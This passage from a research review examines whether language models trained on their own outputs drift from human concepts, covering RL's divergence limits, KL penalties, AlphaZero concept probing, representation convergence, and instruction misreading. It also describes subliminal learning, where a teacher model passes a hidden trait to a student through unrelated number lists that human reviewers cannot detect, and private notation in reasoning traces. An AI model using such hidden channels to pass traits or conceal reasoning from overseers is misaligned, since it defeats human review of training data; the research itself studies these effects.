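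Besides how new the task was to them, the three models also differ in developer and training data, and only one already had much of the skill. Training a single model on several tasks of increasing novelty would test the hypothesis better.

Models from separate RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma were worse at following each other's traces than models from separate fine-tuning runs. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction, as one would expect if chance rather than a shared bias decides which habits survive. But the fine-tuned models all imitate the same solutions, so they are bound to resemble each other. A more informative test would be whether an RLVR model can follow its own traces better than those from other runs of the same base model.

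Like the trace about the dog and its grooming, a trace from the Llama model contains odd usage. It has "2 - 25 = 23" for "2 fewer jewels than Aaron", where Aaron has 25. The answer is right, but the numbers follow the order of the English phrase. If the model did this consistently, the minus sign would have acquired a new meaning. However, a trace from a fine-tuned Gemma model contains "10 - 15 = 5", so such reversals are not specific to RLVR. Lee and colleagues counted how often "punk" recurred, but Sullivan and Koller did not do this for any odd usage, and they describe their examples as anecdotal.

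They did confirm that the traces affected the models' answers. When they replaced a trace with one of similar length from another problem, the probability of the original answer fell in every model.

### Why reinforcement learning can stay close to its starting point

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed a model less than supervised fine-tuning did. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, as well as a model that controls a robot. The reward depended only on success, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on unrelated benchmarks for common sense, general knowledge, programming and other skills.

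As the models improved at the new task, their scores on the unrelated benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell considerably with fine-tuning. In mathematics, even small gains from fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in those scores. The best predictor of this forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even.

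The digit network also helped to explain the difference. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so the network could label the digits correctly in many ways. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labelling was closest to the network's original behaviour and fine-tuned on that. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the output of a network trained by reinforcement learning worked as well as reinforcement learning itself. The training data therefore mattered more than the algorithm, and training a model on text close to its own writing can disturb it less than training it on text from elsewhere.

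Reinforcement learning stays close to the model's existing wording because it can only reward what the model already writes. Suppose a model solves a problem in ordinary wording in 20% of its attempts, solves it in a private notation in 0.1%, and otherwise fails. If training scales up all correct attempts equally, ordinary wording ends up with 20/20.1, or 99.5%, of the probability. But if ordinary wording never solves the problem, only the private notation earns reward, and its share of attempts can grow from 0.1% to 100%.

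Keeping only the correct attempts divides each one's probability by the original success rate p, so the KL divergence from the trained model to the original is −ln p. This is 1.6 for the first problem and 6.9 for the second, and it is the smallest divergence possible for a model that is always right. The two papers are therefore compatible, because reinforcement learning tends to find the successful model closest to the original, but that model is farther away for a task at which the original almost always fails.

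Shenfeld and colleagues' results are only indirect evidence about human grounding, because they measured distance from the original model, not from human language use. A model that stays close to its starting point keeps any drift from human usage it already had. The benchmarks measured skills, so a model could keep its scores while its reasoning traces became harder for people to read.

### What a KL penalty preserves

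Developers can also add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The aim is then to maximise

E[r(o)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where o is everything the model writes for a prompt, r(o) is its reward, π_ref is the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty.

The solution follows from defining a new distribution,

π*(o) = π_ref(o) × e^(r(o)/β) / Z,

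where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(o) = β × ln(π*(o)/π_ref(o)) + β × ln Z. If we substitute this for the reward, the terms with π_ref cancel and the whole expression becomes

β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is largest when the KL divergence is zero, so the best model is π* itself.

The formula has the same form as the one for selection by people, with correctness in place of preference, so texts with equal rewards again keep their original proportions. If the reference model writes "sofa" nine times as often as "settee" in otherwise identical correct solutions, the trained model will do so too. The trained model therefore keeps whatever human usage the reference model had, as long as the wording doesn't affect success.

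The drawback appears on hard problems. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, so training multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). The table shows the highest possible success rate on three problems that the reference model solves at different rates.

| β | Starting at 50% | Starting at 1% | Starting at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 60% | 0.015% |
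| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

A penalty with β = 0.2 hardly affects a problem that the reference model solves half the time, but it prevents reliable success on a problem that the reference model almost never solves. This is a more practical version of the trade-off in Theorem 3, with the distance measured from a known model instead of an unknown human distribution.

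DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with an extremely weak penalty, β = 0.001. Rewards between 0 and 1 can rise by at most 1, so the optimal model's KL divergence from the reference can be as high as 1/β, or 1,000 per response. DeepSeek's algorithm also rescales the rewards within each group, which weakens the penalty further. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese is therefore not evidence that a stronger penalty would fail to prevent it.

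DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps made up 26 rounds. If training reached the optimum in each round, k rounds would have the same effect as one run with the penalty reduced from β to β/k, just as repeated selection by people acts like a weaker penalty. Real training doesn't reach the optimum in each round, but a reference that moves with the model can slow its drift but not stop it.

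The KL penalty protects better against private code than against narrowing because of the order of its distributions. It uses KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is large when a model writes things that the reference model would hardly ever write, but is much less sensitive to lost words. If the reference model writes "settee" 10% of the time and the trained model never does, the penalty for that choice is only β × ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105β. Sullivan and Koller's measure reverses the order, so the same loss would count as infinite drift.

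## Do the concepts inside the model move away from human ones?

The concepts inside a model can move away from human ones, but there is little direct evidence on whether this happens when language models train on their own text. The best-studied case is a chess program that learned without human games and developed many of the concepts that chess players use, along with some that they don't. Experiments on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text even though the text is unrelated to the trait, show that generated data can also change a model in ways that people reading the data would not notice.

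A model's output and its internal concepts can change separately. Sampling at a lower temperature makes a model write "settee" less often without changing the network. Two models can also behave alike while working differently inside. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) trained two copies of a model on different kinds of generated data, and both came to favour cats. One copy had learned to add a vector for cats at one layer of the network, while the other showed no such pattern.

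### What a probe can show

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a concept from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input. To probe for the two senses of "bank", a researcher would label sentences by sense, run them through the model, and record the activations z at one layer. Without changing the model, the researcher would then fit weights w and a constant b so that w·z + b is high for one sense and low for the other, and test the result on new sentences.

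If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in an accessible form. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful one could work out the concept by itself from raw information about the input. But even a simple probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, such as the word "river" nearby, and its success doesn't show that the model uses the information. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the model may store the concept in a more complicated form.

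### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses both to explore possible continuations. The network started from random weights and learned to predict the moves the search favored and the results of the games. In the version researchers probed, training took a million steps, and the newest network took over generating the games every 1,000 steps. This is a form of recursive training without a human generation 0.

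McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed this network for human concepts in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). They defined a concept as anything a program can calculate from a chess position, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They wrote 116 concepts themselves and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine with a hand-written formula for judging positions. For each concept, they trained a separate probe at every layer and at many points in the network's training. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions.

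They also probed the raw board input and an untrained network to check that training had created the information. An earlier version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues' *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that probes after ten layers accounted for very little of the variation in Stockfish's overall score early in training, but for over 75% from 64,000 steps onwards. Many other concepts became easier to decode from about 32,000 steps, and a second training run with a different random start developed similarly.

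The match with human concepts was incomplete. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were almost impossible to decode, possibly because the probes could use only a small part of each layer. The match with Stockfish's threat score rose during training and then fell as AlphaZero became stronger. This score combines which threats exist with an estimate of how serious they are. Probes could still decode more specific facts well, such as whether a player could capture the queen. AlphaZero may therefore have represented the same threats as Stockfish but weighted them differently, or it may have stored the information in a form that the probes missed.

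A mismatch between AlphaZero and Stockfish can come from how each system handles captures rather than from a disagreement about the game. The probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score included 12 positions where it rated White too highly, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because its search handles them separately, while AlphaZero's network has to account for some of them.

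### Concepts beyond human play

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. According to their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, then counted the independent dimensions along which the activations varied. At one late layer, the activations varied along 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, although the raw positions had almost the same number (728 and 730). This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but a dimension need not correspond to a concept.

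To find individual concepts, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose in a position with those it rejected. They searched for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the chosen and rejected continuations. If AlphaZero chose a plan because it gained space, for example, v should respond to space. When they tested the method on human concepts, adding a vector like this to the activations could make AlphaZero better at puzzles on the same theme. This is evidence that the network used the concept, which a probe alone can't provide.

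Fewer than 2% of the candidate vectors passed two filters. The researchers first tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on example positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could represent those vectors too well.

Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on some of the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The scores below are calculated from the percentages and total number of puzzles in the preprint.

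| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group that practised on other puzzles, and the second set may have been easier. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players may have partly learned its general style.

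The new concepts were mostly familiar ideas that AlphaZero combined or prioritised differently. In one puzzle, it used a bishop to provoke a weakening pawn move, an idea any grandmaster would understand, but the weakness also made a later queen sacrifice work. A player who had missed every puzzle on this concept solved two of four after studying it. Another concept involved playing for space and active pieces while behind in material, and the player who studied it apparently didn't learn it.

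Chess is a favourable case for finding human concepts in a machine because AlphaZero plays by the same rules and pursues the same goal as people do. Self-play can't change those rules, and a network that stopped recognising check would lose games. Word meanings aren't fixed in this way. If a model starts to use "settee" for footstools and its successor trains on that text, the new usage will help the successor predict its training data.

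### Comparing two representations

Researchers use probes to test for a concept they have already chosen. They can also compare how two systems organise the same items. To do this, they compare which items lie close together in each network rather than comparing activations directly, because the tenth number in one network's activations has no particular connection to the tenth number in the other's.

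One common measure is the share of each item's nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. If "horse" has "donkey", "pony" and "mule" as its nearest neighbours in one network and "donkey", "pony" and "cow" in the other, the overlap is two thirds. Two unrelated networks would share about 1% of neighbours by chance if there were 1,000 items and ten neighbours each.

Like the compositionality score, this measure can miss swapped meanings. If "left" and "right" are each other's closest neighbours and share all their other neighbours, a network that reversed them could have the same neighbour lists. The comparison also depends on the chosen items, so a test with animal photographs gives no information about legal terms. And two models can resemble each other while both differ from people.

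### Reasons to expect convergence

The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, holds that the world itself makes some concepts useful to almost any learner. For example, one can predict much about a gas's behaviour from its temperature and pressure, without tracking each molecule. Learners with very different designs should therefore arrive at such concepts, and people should already have many of them.

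In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) survey evidence that different neural networks represent data in increasingly similar ways. They also find that as vision and language models get larger, the two kinds become more alike in which items they represent as similar. They hypothesise that networks are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality.

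*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formalizes the hypothesis. Each kind of data, such as images or text, comes from the same hidden state of the world through its own generating process, and a good learner reverses that process. But a learner can recover only what the process leaves in the data, so it can't distinguish two situations that lead to identical text. A model that no longer distinguishes two situations will write about them in the same way, so a model trained on that text can't learn the difference from it.

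Huh and colleagues also describe what the shared model would look like. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), it would reproduce how much more often than chance two events a and b occur together, measured as

PMI(a, b) = log(P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))).

Suppose 10% of texts mention a wedding, 10% mention a church, and 5% mention both. If the two were independent, only 1% would mention both, so the measure is ln(5%/1%) = ln 5, about 1.61. If each still appears in 10% of generated texts but both appear together in only 2%, the measure falls to ln 2, about 0.69. A model that learned this generated corpus perfectly would learn a weaker connection between weddings and churches than the human text contained. A model that converges to the statistics of its corpus therefore stays close to the world only if the corpus still reflects the world.

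Critics dispute the hypothesis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that networks' representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation, arguing that a representation can't converge to a set of events in the world because such a set is not a representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. It adds that better-performing models have more similar representations only when researchers measure similarity by shared neighbours.

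*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, challenges the technical evidence for alignment. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises their view that some of the apparent alignment may come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as the space of possible correlations grows. It also raises a philosophical objection called the disjunction problem. An internal state that occurs whenever a network sees a horse might represent horses, or it might represent "horses, or cows on a dark night". If the data contain no such cows, correlations can't show which of these it represents. Similarly, a network could pass every similarity test on "settee" even if its concept also covered footstools, as long as the tests included no footstools.

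Comparing models with people would be more relevant to human grounding than comparing networks with each other. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to brains by treating brain activity as another view of the same reality. If the hypothesis is correct and brains share the same representation, the factors that make models more alike should also make them more like brains.

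### Concepts that only people enforce

The argument for divergence is that training on self-generated text does not reward a model for keeping a distinction that matters only to people. If one generation blurs the distinction, the next can predict its training text well without learning that distinction.

The convergence and divergence views disagree most about social, legal and moral terms. Convergence is most plausible for physical kinds, because many of their properties go together. A horse has a typical shape, gait, diet and ancestry, so a model that lost one of these clues could still identify the category from the others. In English contract law, by contrast, "consideration" means something of value that each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. Courts and lawyers maintain that meaning, and a model could lose it without getting worse at physics. Moral terms such as "fair"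 and "cruel" are harder still, because people disagree about where they apply and might not notice a gradual shift.

A model that learns from real judgments needs the court's concepts to predict its decisions. Supporters of convergence could therefore reply that learning to predict the world includes learning human concepts, because people are part of the world. This reply doesn't cover a model that trains on its own imitations of judgments, since it only has to predict those imitations.

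Whether a model keeps a human concept probably depends most on whether anything outside the model still enforces it, and less on whether the concept is physical or social. Check in chess is a human invention, yet AlphaZero learned it because every game enforced it. A model could similarly keep the legal meaning of "consideration" if its training compared its answers with real court judgments.

This is an argument about incentives. Testing it would require controlling for word frequency, because many legal terms are rarer than words for animals, and sampling error removes rare senses first. A fair experiment would take physical and legal terms that are equally common in the original corpus and follow both over several generations.

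### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. They then train a student model on the remaining lists, without ever giving it the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers cats.

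A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On a number prompt, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. One training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is a positive multiple of ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative, so the step can't point away from the teacher's change.

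Learning the numbers therefore moves the student partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, unless the trait left the numbers unchanged. This makes the trait more likely to appear but doesn't guarantee it. If the student starts from different weights, its matrix differs from the teacher's, and the dot product can be negative.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the teacher and student models need to have in common. The experiments used small models that had not learned to follow instructions, most of them from the Pythia family. The teachers were trained to prefer an animal, and control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase over its own control in those cases.

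| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer was usually much stronger within one model, but it occurred in every condition, so a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language.

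Other results suggest that the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Transfer was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole network. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test repeated the system prompt from training, but in only 12.9% without it. Tang and colleagues, who used different models and training settings, did find transfer when they trained the whole network, so LoRA can't be the full explanation.

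### What is private to a model family

Qureshi's (2026) interview with Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, calls the signal in the numbers a model-specific "fingerprint". It differs from the private code in a reasoning trace, which a model reads and uses as it works. Hadley and Gultepe report that the original study also asked language models to identify the trait from the number lists, and they failed. A model that reads the lists doesn't find "cats" in them, and they affect it only when it trains on them.

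Hadley and Gultepe think the link between a preference and the numbers comes from accidental connections in the network. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the teacher had relied on meaningful associations, such as cats and the number nine, the noise should have weakened transfer. The result supports their explanation, though they say it doesn't prove noise is the only cause.

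*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference often spreads to similar traits in the student, so a teacher that favours emerald can make a student favour related colours. Sometimes the related trait increases more than the original one. Even if the signal is accidental, the concepts it affects may remain organised much as people would expect.

Some of the signal isn't specific to one model family. Tang and colleagues replaced the teachers' lists with random numbers that matched only how often each number had come first in the teacher's answers. These kept 40–92% of the transfer within the same model in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. When students instead learned from the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities, those from the teacher's own model had no consistent advantage, and removing animal names from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer.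 A person could have found much of that signal by looking at the probabilities, even though the training text didn't mention the animal.

Abilities can also pass through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a teacher model's unrelated text. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual tests can't show whether a student has acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept the teacher favours. A student that says "owl" more often may not prefer owls in any other way.

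These results matter for recursive training because each model usually comes from the same family as the one before. In Guo, Wu and Yiu's experiment, every generation started from the same pretrained network. If a model in such a chain began to use "settee" for footstools, its successor might pick up the usage from the rest of the text even if developers removed every sentence that contained it. However, these results come from tests of preferences, skills and some other behaviours, so they don't show that a changed word meaning would pass on in this way.

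### Following a concept across generations

Guo, Wu and Yiu, and separately Gambetta and colleagues, experimented with chains of language models. They measured what the models wrote, predicted and answered, not their activations, so we can't tell from their results whether the later models had lost a concept or only stopped expressing it.

Probes could help to separate changes in a model's concepts from changes in its output. A researcher could train a probe for the senses of "bank" on generation 0 and apply it unchanged to later generations, using the same human sentences each time, and also train a new probe on each generation. If the old probe failed but the new one worked, the model would still distinguish the senses but store the difference in another way. If both failed, the distinction would probably be gone, or at least much harder to read. If both still worked but the model had stopped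 writing about river banks, its output would have narrowed but not its concepts.

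## Does the drift make human instructions harder to interpret?

A model that has lost a rare sense of a word is likely to misread requests that use the word in that sense. Probability theory shows how this could happen, but the experiments described here don't establish whether it happens in large language models. They mostly test whether later models write coherently, know facts or solve problems, and a model can fail all of these tests even if it understands the request.

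### Misreading, non-compliance and misread replies

Suppose someone in a British office asks an AI assistant to "table" a proposal. In British usage this means putting it up for discussion, but in American usage it means postponing it, so the user and the assistant could misunderstand each other in several ways.

| Failure | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The model postpones the proposal | It succeeds if the request says "put this on the agenda" instead |
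| Non-compliance | The model can say what the person wants but leaves the agenda unchanged | It fails even if the wording is unambiguous |
| Misread reply | The model adds the proposal and reports that it is "gated on Thursday's meeting", which the person takes to mean blocked | The action is right, but readers misstate what the reply says |

Non-compliance here includes cases where the model is unable to comply. A model may understand a request but fail to follow it because it lacks a fact or skill the request requires, or because its training favoured some other behaviour.

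When people failed to understand the speakers in the picture games, or reader models failed to follow a reasoning trace, the problem was in what a model wrote, so those results concern misread replies. A benchmark score could fall because a model misread an instruction or because it didn't comply, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

### How a lost sense changes the reading

A reader who meets an ambiguous word has to combine how common each sense is with what the context suggests. By Bayes' rule, the odds of sense B over sense A after seeing the context equal

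(odds before) × P(context | B) / P(context | A).

Suppose that 90% of people who ask to "table" something want it postponed and 10% want it discussed. One such request also mentions Thursday's agenda, which people are 20 times as likely to mention when they want a discussion as when they want a postponement. For a human reader, the odds that the writer wants a discussion rise from 1/9 to 20/9, a probability of about 69%.

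Suppose the model's prior for B has fallen to about 0.18%, as in the "bank" example after ten rounds of sampling at a temperature of 0.9. The same clue raises the odds from 1/545 to 20/545, a probability of only about 3.5%. The model weighs the clue correctly but still postpones the proposal.

More context can make up for the low prior. The next table assumes that the clues are independent and that each favours B by 20 to 1.

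| Clues | Human reader's probability of B | Model's probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.18% |
| One | 69% | 3.5% |
| Two | 98% | 42% |
| Three | 99.9% | 94% |

A person who writes a detailed request may therefore never notice the loss, while someone who writes one short line gets the opposite of what they wanted.

Such a change barely affects average scores. Suppose the rare sense matters for one token in 100,000 of a test text, and the model's probability for that token falls from 69% to 3.5%. Perplexity is then multiplied by (0.69/0.035)^(1/100,000), so a value of 10 rises to 10.0003. Accuracy also changes little. If two requests in a benchmark of 1,000 depend on the rare sense, misreading both lowers the score by 0.2 percentage points, which is much less than the 1.3 points or so by which chance typically moves a score of 80%. A model that always reads "table" in its common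 sense is also right nine times out of ten.

The calculation assumes that the prior falls while the clue keeps its strength. Selection could have this effect. If a filter disfavours sense B by the same factor in all messages, the odds of B fall by that factor whether or not the message mentions an agenda.

Low-temperature sampling works differently, because it strengthens whichever option is already more likely in a given context, which is B in messages that mention the agenda. If a single token determined the sense, ten rounds at a temperature of 0.9 would raise B in those messages from 69% to about 91%, while B would almost disappear from messages with no clue to the sense. The model would then assign B a higher probability in this request than a person would.

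That protection depends on the generated text still containing such messages. If "table" occurs 10,000 times in a corpus, sense B appears about 1,000 times at a 10% share, but only 18 times at a 0.18% share. With so few examples, a model may not learn which clues go with the sense. If it treated the agenda as favouring B by only 5 to 1, with a prior of 0.18%, its probability for B would be about 0.9%.

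### Concepts with no counterpart

A stronger claim, from discussions of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), is that a system with foreign concepts may lack the concept an instruction refers to. In the Bayesian example, the human sense would then have a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence could raise because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The system would have to act on its nearest concept, which might match the human one in ordinary cases but differ in unusual ones.

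John Wentworth presents this argument in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) as his best guess at the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. The argument first assumes that the natural abstraction hypothesis is false. That hypothesis, which is Wentworth's own, is that very different learners should arrive at many of the concepts people use.

If the hypothesis fails badly enough, no faithful translation exists from human concepts into the system's own, perhaps because it would be too long to fit in the system. The system then can't reliably represent what human words mean, so it can't reliably follow instructions or "do what I mean". Wentworth calls this version oversimplified. In the more realistic version, a translation exists but is long, so developers would have to instil it in the system with very high precision. Wentworth puts the chance that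 Yudkowsky is basically right about this at perhaps 10–20%.

Yudkowsky's reply to the post is more moderate than the extreme version. He expects some agreement on concepts like electrons, which are used only to predict the natural world, and more divergence on concepts tied to actions. He expects the largest differences in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", a concept that a system might lack because it has nothing like human effort.

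This example matters more for instructions than the electron example does, since people constantly ask for explanations that are easy to understand. The Anthropic engineer's account of Claude's dense prose could describe a mild case of this drift. It could also describe non-compliance, where a model can predict what people find easy but still writes densely because its training rewarded something else. Asking the model which of two explanations a person would find easier could help to tell the difference.

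One commenter on the post objects that a system with wholly foreign concepts couldn't understand human books either, so it would have to rebuild science from scratch. The objection is especially strong for language models because they learn by predicting what people write, and they could hardly do that well without tracking many of the distinctions people make.

A defender of the argument can answer that a system can predict people without sharing their concepts. In an extreme thought experiment, it might predict a speaker's next word by simulating the speaker's physics. As long as people check the system's answers, those answers have to match how people use a word. When the system acts where nobody can check, it relies on its own extrapolation, which may differ from what people would have said.

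The argument concerns very powerful future systems and does not depend on self-generated data, though training on such data can remove the human answers that correct the extrapolation. But a language model that first learned from people already has a good deal of information about how they use words, so the strong claim would apply only if further training erased a concept completely rather than just making it rare. The experiments on recursive training have not clearly shown this.

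### Does comprehension drift along with production?

The worry about instructions depends on the premise that a model that stops using a word with a particular meaning also stops understanding that meaning. There is some reason to expect this, because the same network reads and writes, and training on new text changes the weights used for both. But people understand many words they never use, and lowering the sampling temperature narrows a model's output without changing its weights.

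The training data can also help a model keep understanding human instructions. In reinforcement learning on problems that people wrote, a model that misreads the problem will usually get the wrong answer and earn no reward. Its reasoning trace can therefore drift while its reading of the problem stays close to human usage. This protects the model's understanding only of wording that appears in those problems and affects their answers, so training on school mathematics would do little to preserve the human meaning of "table".

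Human-written prompts are not enough to keep a model's reading of instructions accurate unless the responses are also checked against what people meant. Suppose a developer collects real requests, has a model respond to them, and trains the next model on the pairs without checking the responses. If the first model always takes "table the proposal" to mean "postpone it", even when British users want it discussed, the next model learns the same mistake, although the requests came from people.

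The protection is even weaker when models also write the requests. A model might write "table the proposal", using "table" to mean "postpone", and supply a response that postpones it. The request and response are consistent, so a judge from the same line of models would probably approve them. Tests that use such requests would also miss the change.

A model can also ask what the person meant, but drift can make it underestimate the need to ask. Suppose an unnecessary question is a tenth as bad as a wrong action, so that asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 10%. With one clue, a human reader would think B was probably right but would still ask, because acting on B would carry a 31% risk of a mistake. The model with a prior of 0.18% would estimate only a 3.5% risk in acting on A, so it would act without asking. By the human reader's figures, it would be wrong 69% of the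 time.

A developer could train a model to ask about ambiguous words even when its probabilities show no uncertainty. The developer would need a list of words to check, but may not know which senses the model has lost. None of the studies cited here measures whether later generations of models ask fewer or worse questions.

### Staying consistent with a story

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Why language models collapse when trained on recursively generated text*, ran an unusually long and severe test. They trained 40 generations of models on short stories, in one series with 1 million parameters and in another with 33 million. Each new model started from random weights, so it retained nothing from earlier training on human text. It learned only from its predecessor's stories, about 600 million tokens in total. These were sampled at a temperature of 1, so the text was not narrowed by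 a low temperature.

The original stories came from TinyStories, a corpus that *TinyStories* (2023) describes as containing only words that three- and four-year-olds usually understand. It is therefore poorly suited to detecting the loss of specialised word senses.

Perplexity on the original stories rose throughout the 40 generations, and more sharply for the smaller models. The variety of tokens in the larger models' stories grew until generation 25, then fell steeply as the models began to repeat themselves. Some passages from late generations consist of "bar" or "frog" repeated. The early growth in variety shows that faithful sampling doesn't necessarily narrow the output at first, because errors can put probability on text that nobody would write.

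To test how the larger models responded to a prompt, the researchers gave them the openings of 44 stories. Each of the eight generations they tested wrote ten continuations per opening, and GPT-3.5 graded these from 0 to 9 for grammar and for consistency with the opening. Both grades declined over the generations, and consistency declined faster. The researchers suggest that grammar is easier to learn because it involves shorter stretches of text.

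They conclude that the models became worse at writing text consistent with "human instructions", but the prompts were unfinished passages to continue, not instructions. One describes a sick rabbit and stops at "She was so weak she could". Many continuations would fit, and none shows whether the model understood a request. A model could also represent the opening correctly but score lower on consistency because it can't write a coherent sentence about it.

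The grading is another reason for doubt, because GPT-3.5 gave surprisingly high grades to about half of the random token sequences from an untrained model. One such sequence received 7 for grammar and 7 for consistency, almost as high as the grades for the first trained model's continuations.

The same study includes tests that are closer to comprehension because the models didn't have to write anything. The researchers fine-tuned each generation on human-labelled examples and then asked, for instance, whether two questions meant the same thing or whether a sentence contained the answer to a question. Accuracy declined over the generations on both tasks, and on some tasks it fell below that of a network with no earlier training. So enough generations of training without human text can make models worse at processing sentences written by people, at least when the models are very small. The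 tests don't show whether particular words had changed their meaning.

### Fluent answers with the wrong facts

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B IT, a one-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions. They trained it for about 15 generations, using 8,000 short blocks of text in each. The previous generation's model wrote 25%, 50% or 100% of the blocks, depending on the run, and the rest came from Wikipedia.

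After each round, the researchers asked the model 100 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, in each of five subjects, such as geography and world religions. They divide the decline into three stages. At first the model answers reliably. Then it becomes less accurate, but its answers are still properly formed and often given with high confidence. Finally its accuracy falls to about the level of guessing and its output stops making sense.

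Accuracy began to fall only in the later generations with 25% generated text, around the middle of the run with 50%, and within the first few generations with 100%. With 100%, the model then went on to the final stage.

One question asks what motivated the Spanish in the Americas. In the 25% run, the fourth generation still gave the correct answer, which was expanding the territory under Spanish control. The sixth generation answered "Escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.94. In the 100% run, the fourth generation produced a fragment about "a brutal and brutal spectacle" instead of choosing an answer. These examples are only illustrations, because generation 0 answered this question correctly in two runs and wrongly in the third, even though it should be the same unmodified model each time.

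The middle stage looks more like non-compliance than misreading. A model that picks one of the listed answers has evidently processed what kind of reply the question calls for, and the simplest explanation for a wrong choice is that the model has lost the fact. It could also have misinterpreted a word in the question, and rewording the questions would help distinguish between these explanations.

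The researchers also changed the form of the request while keeping the questions the same, using US history and the run with 50% generated text.

| Form of the request | Generation at which performance collapsed |
|---|---|
| Three solved examples before the question | 6 |
| The question with lettered options | 7 |
| A request for a short answer, with unlettered options | 8 |

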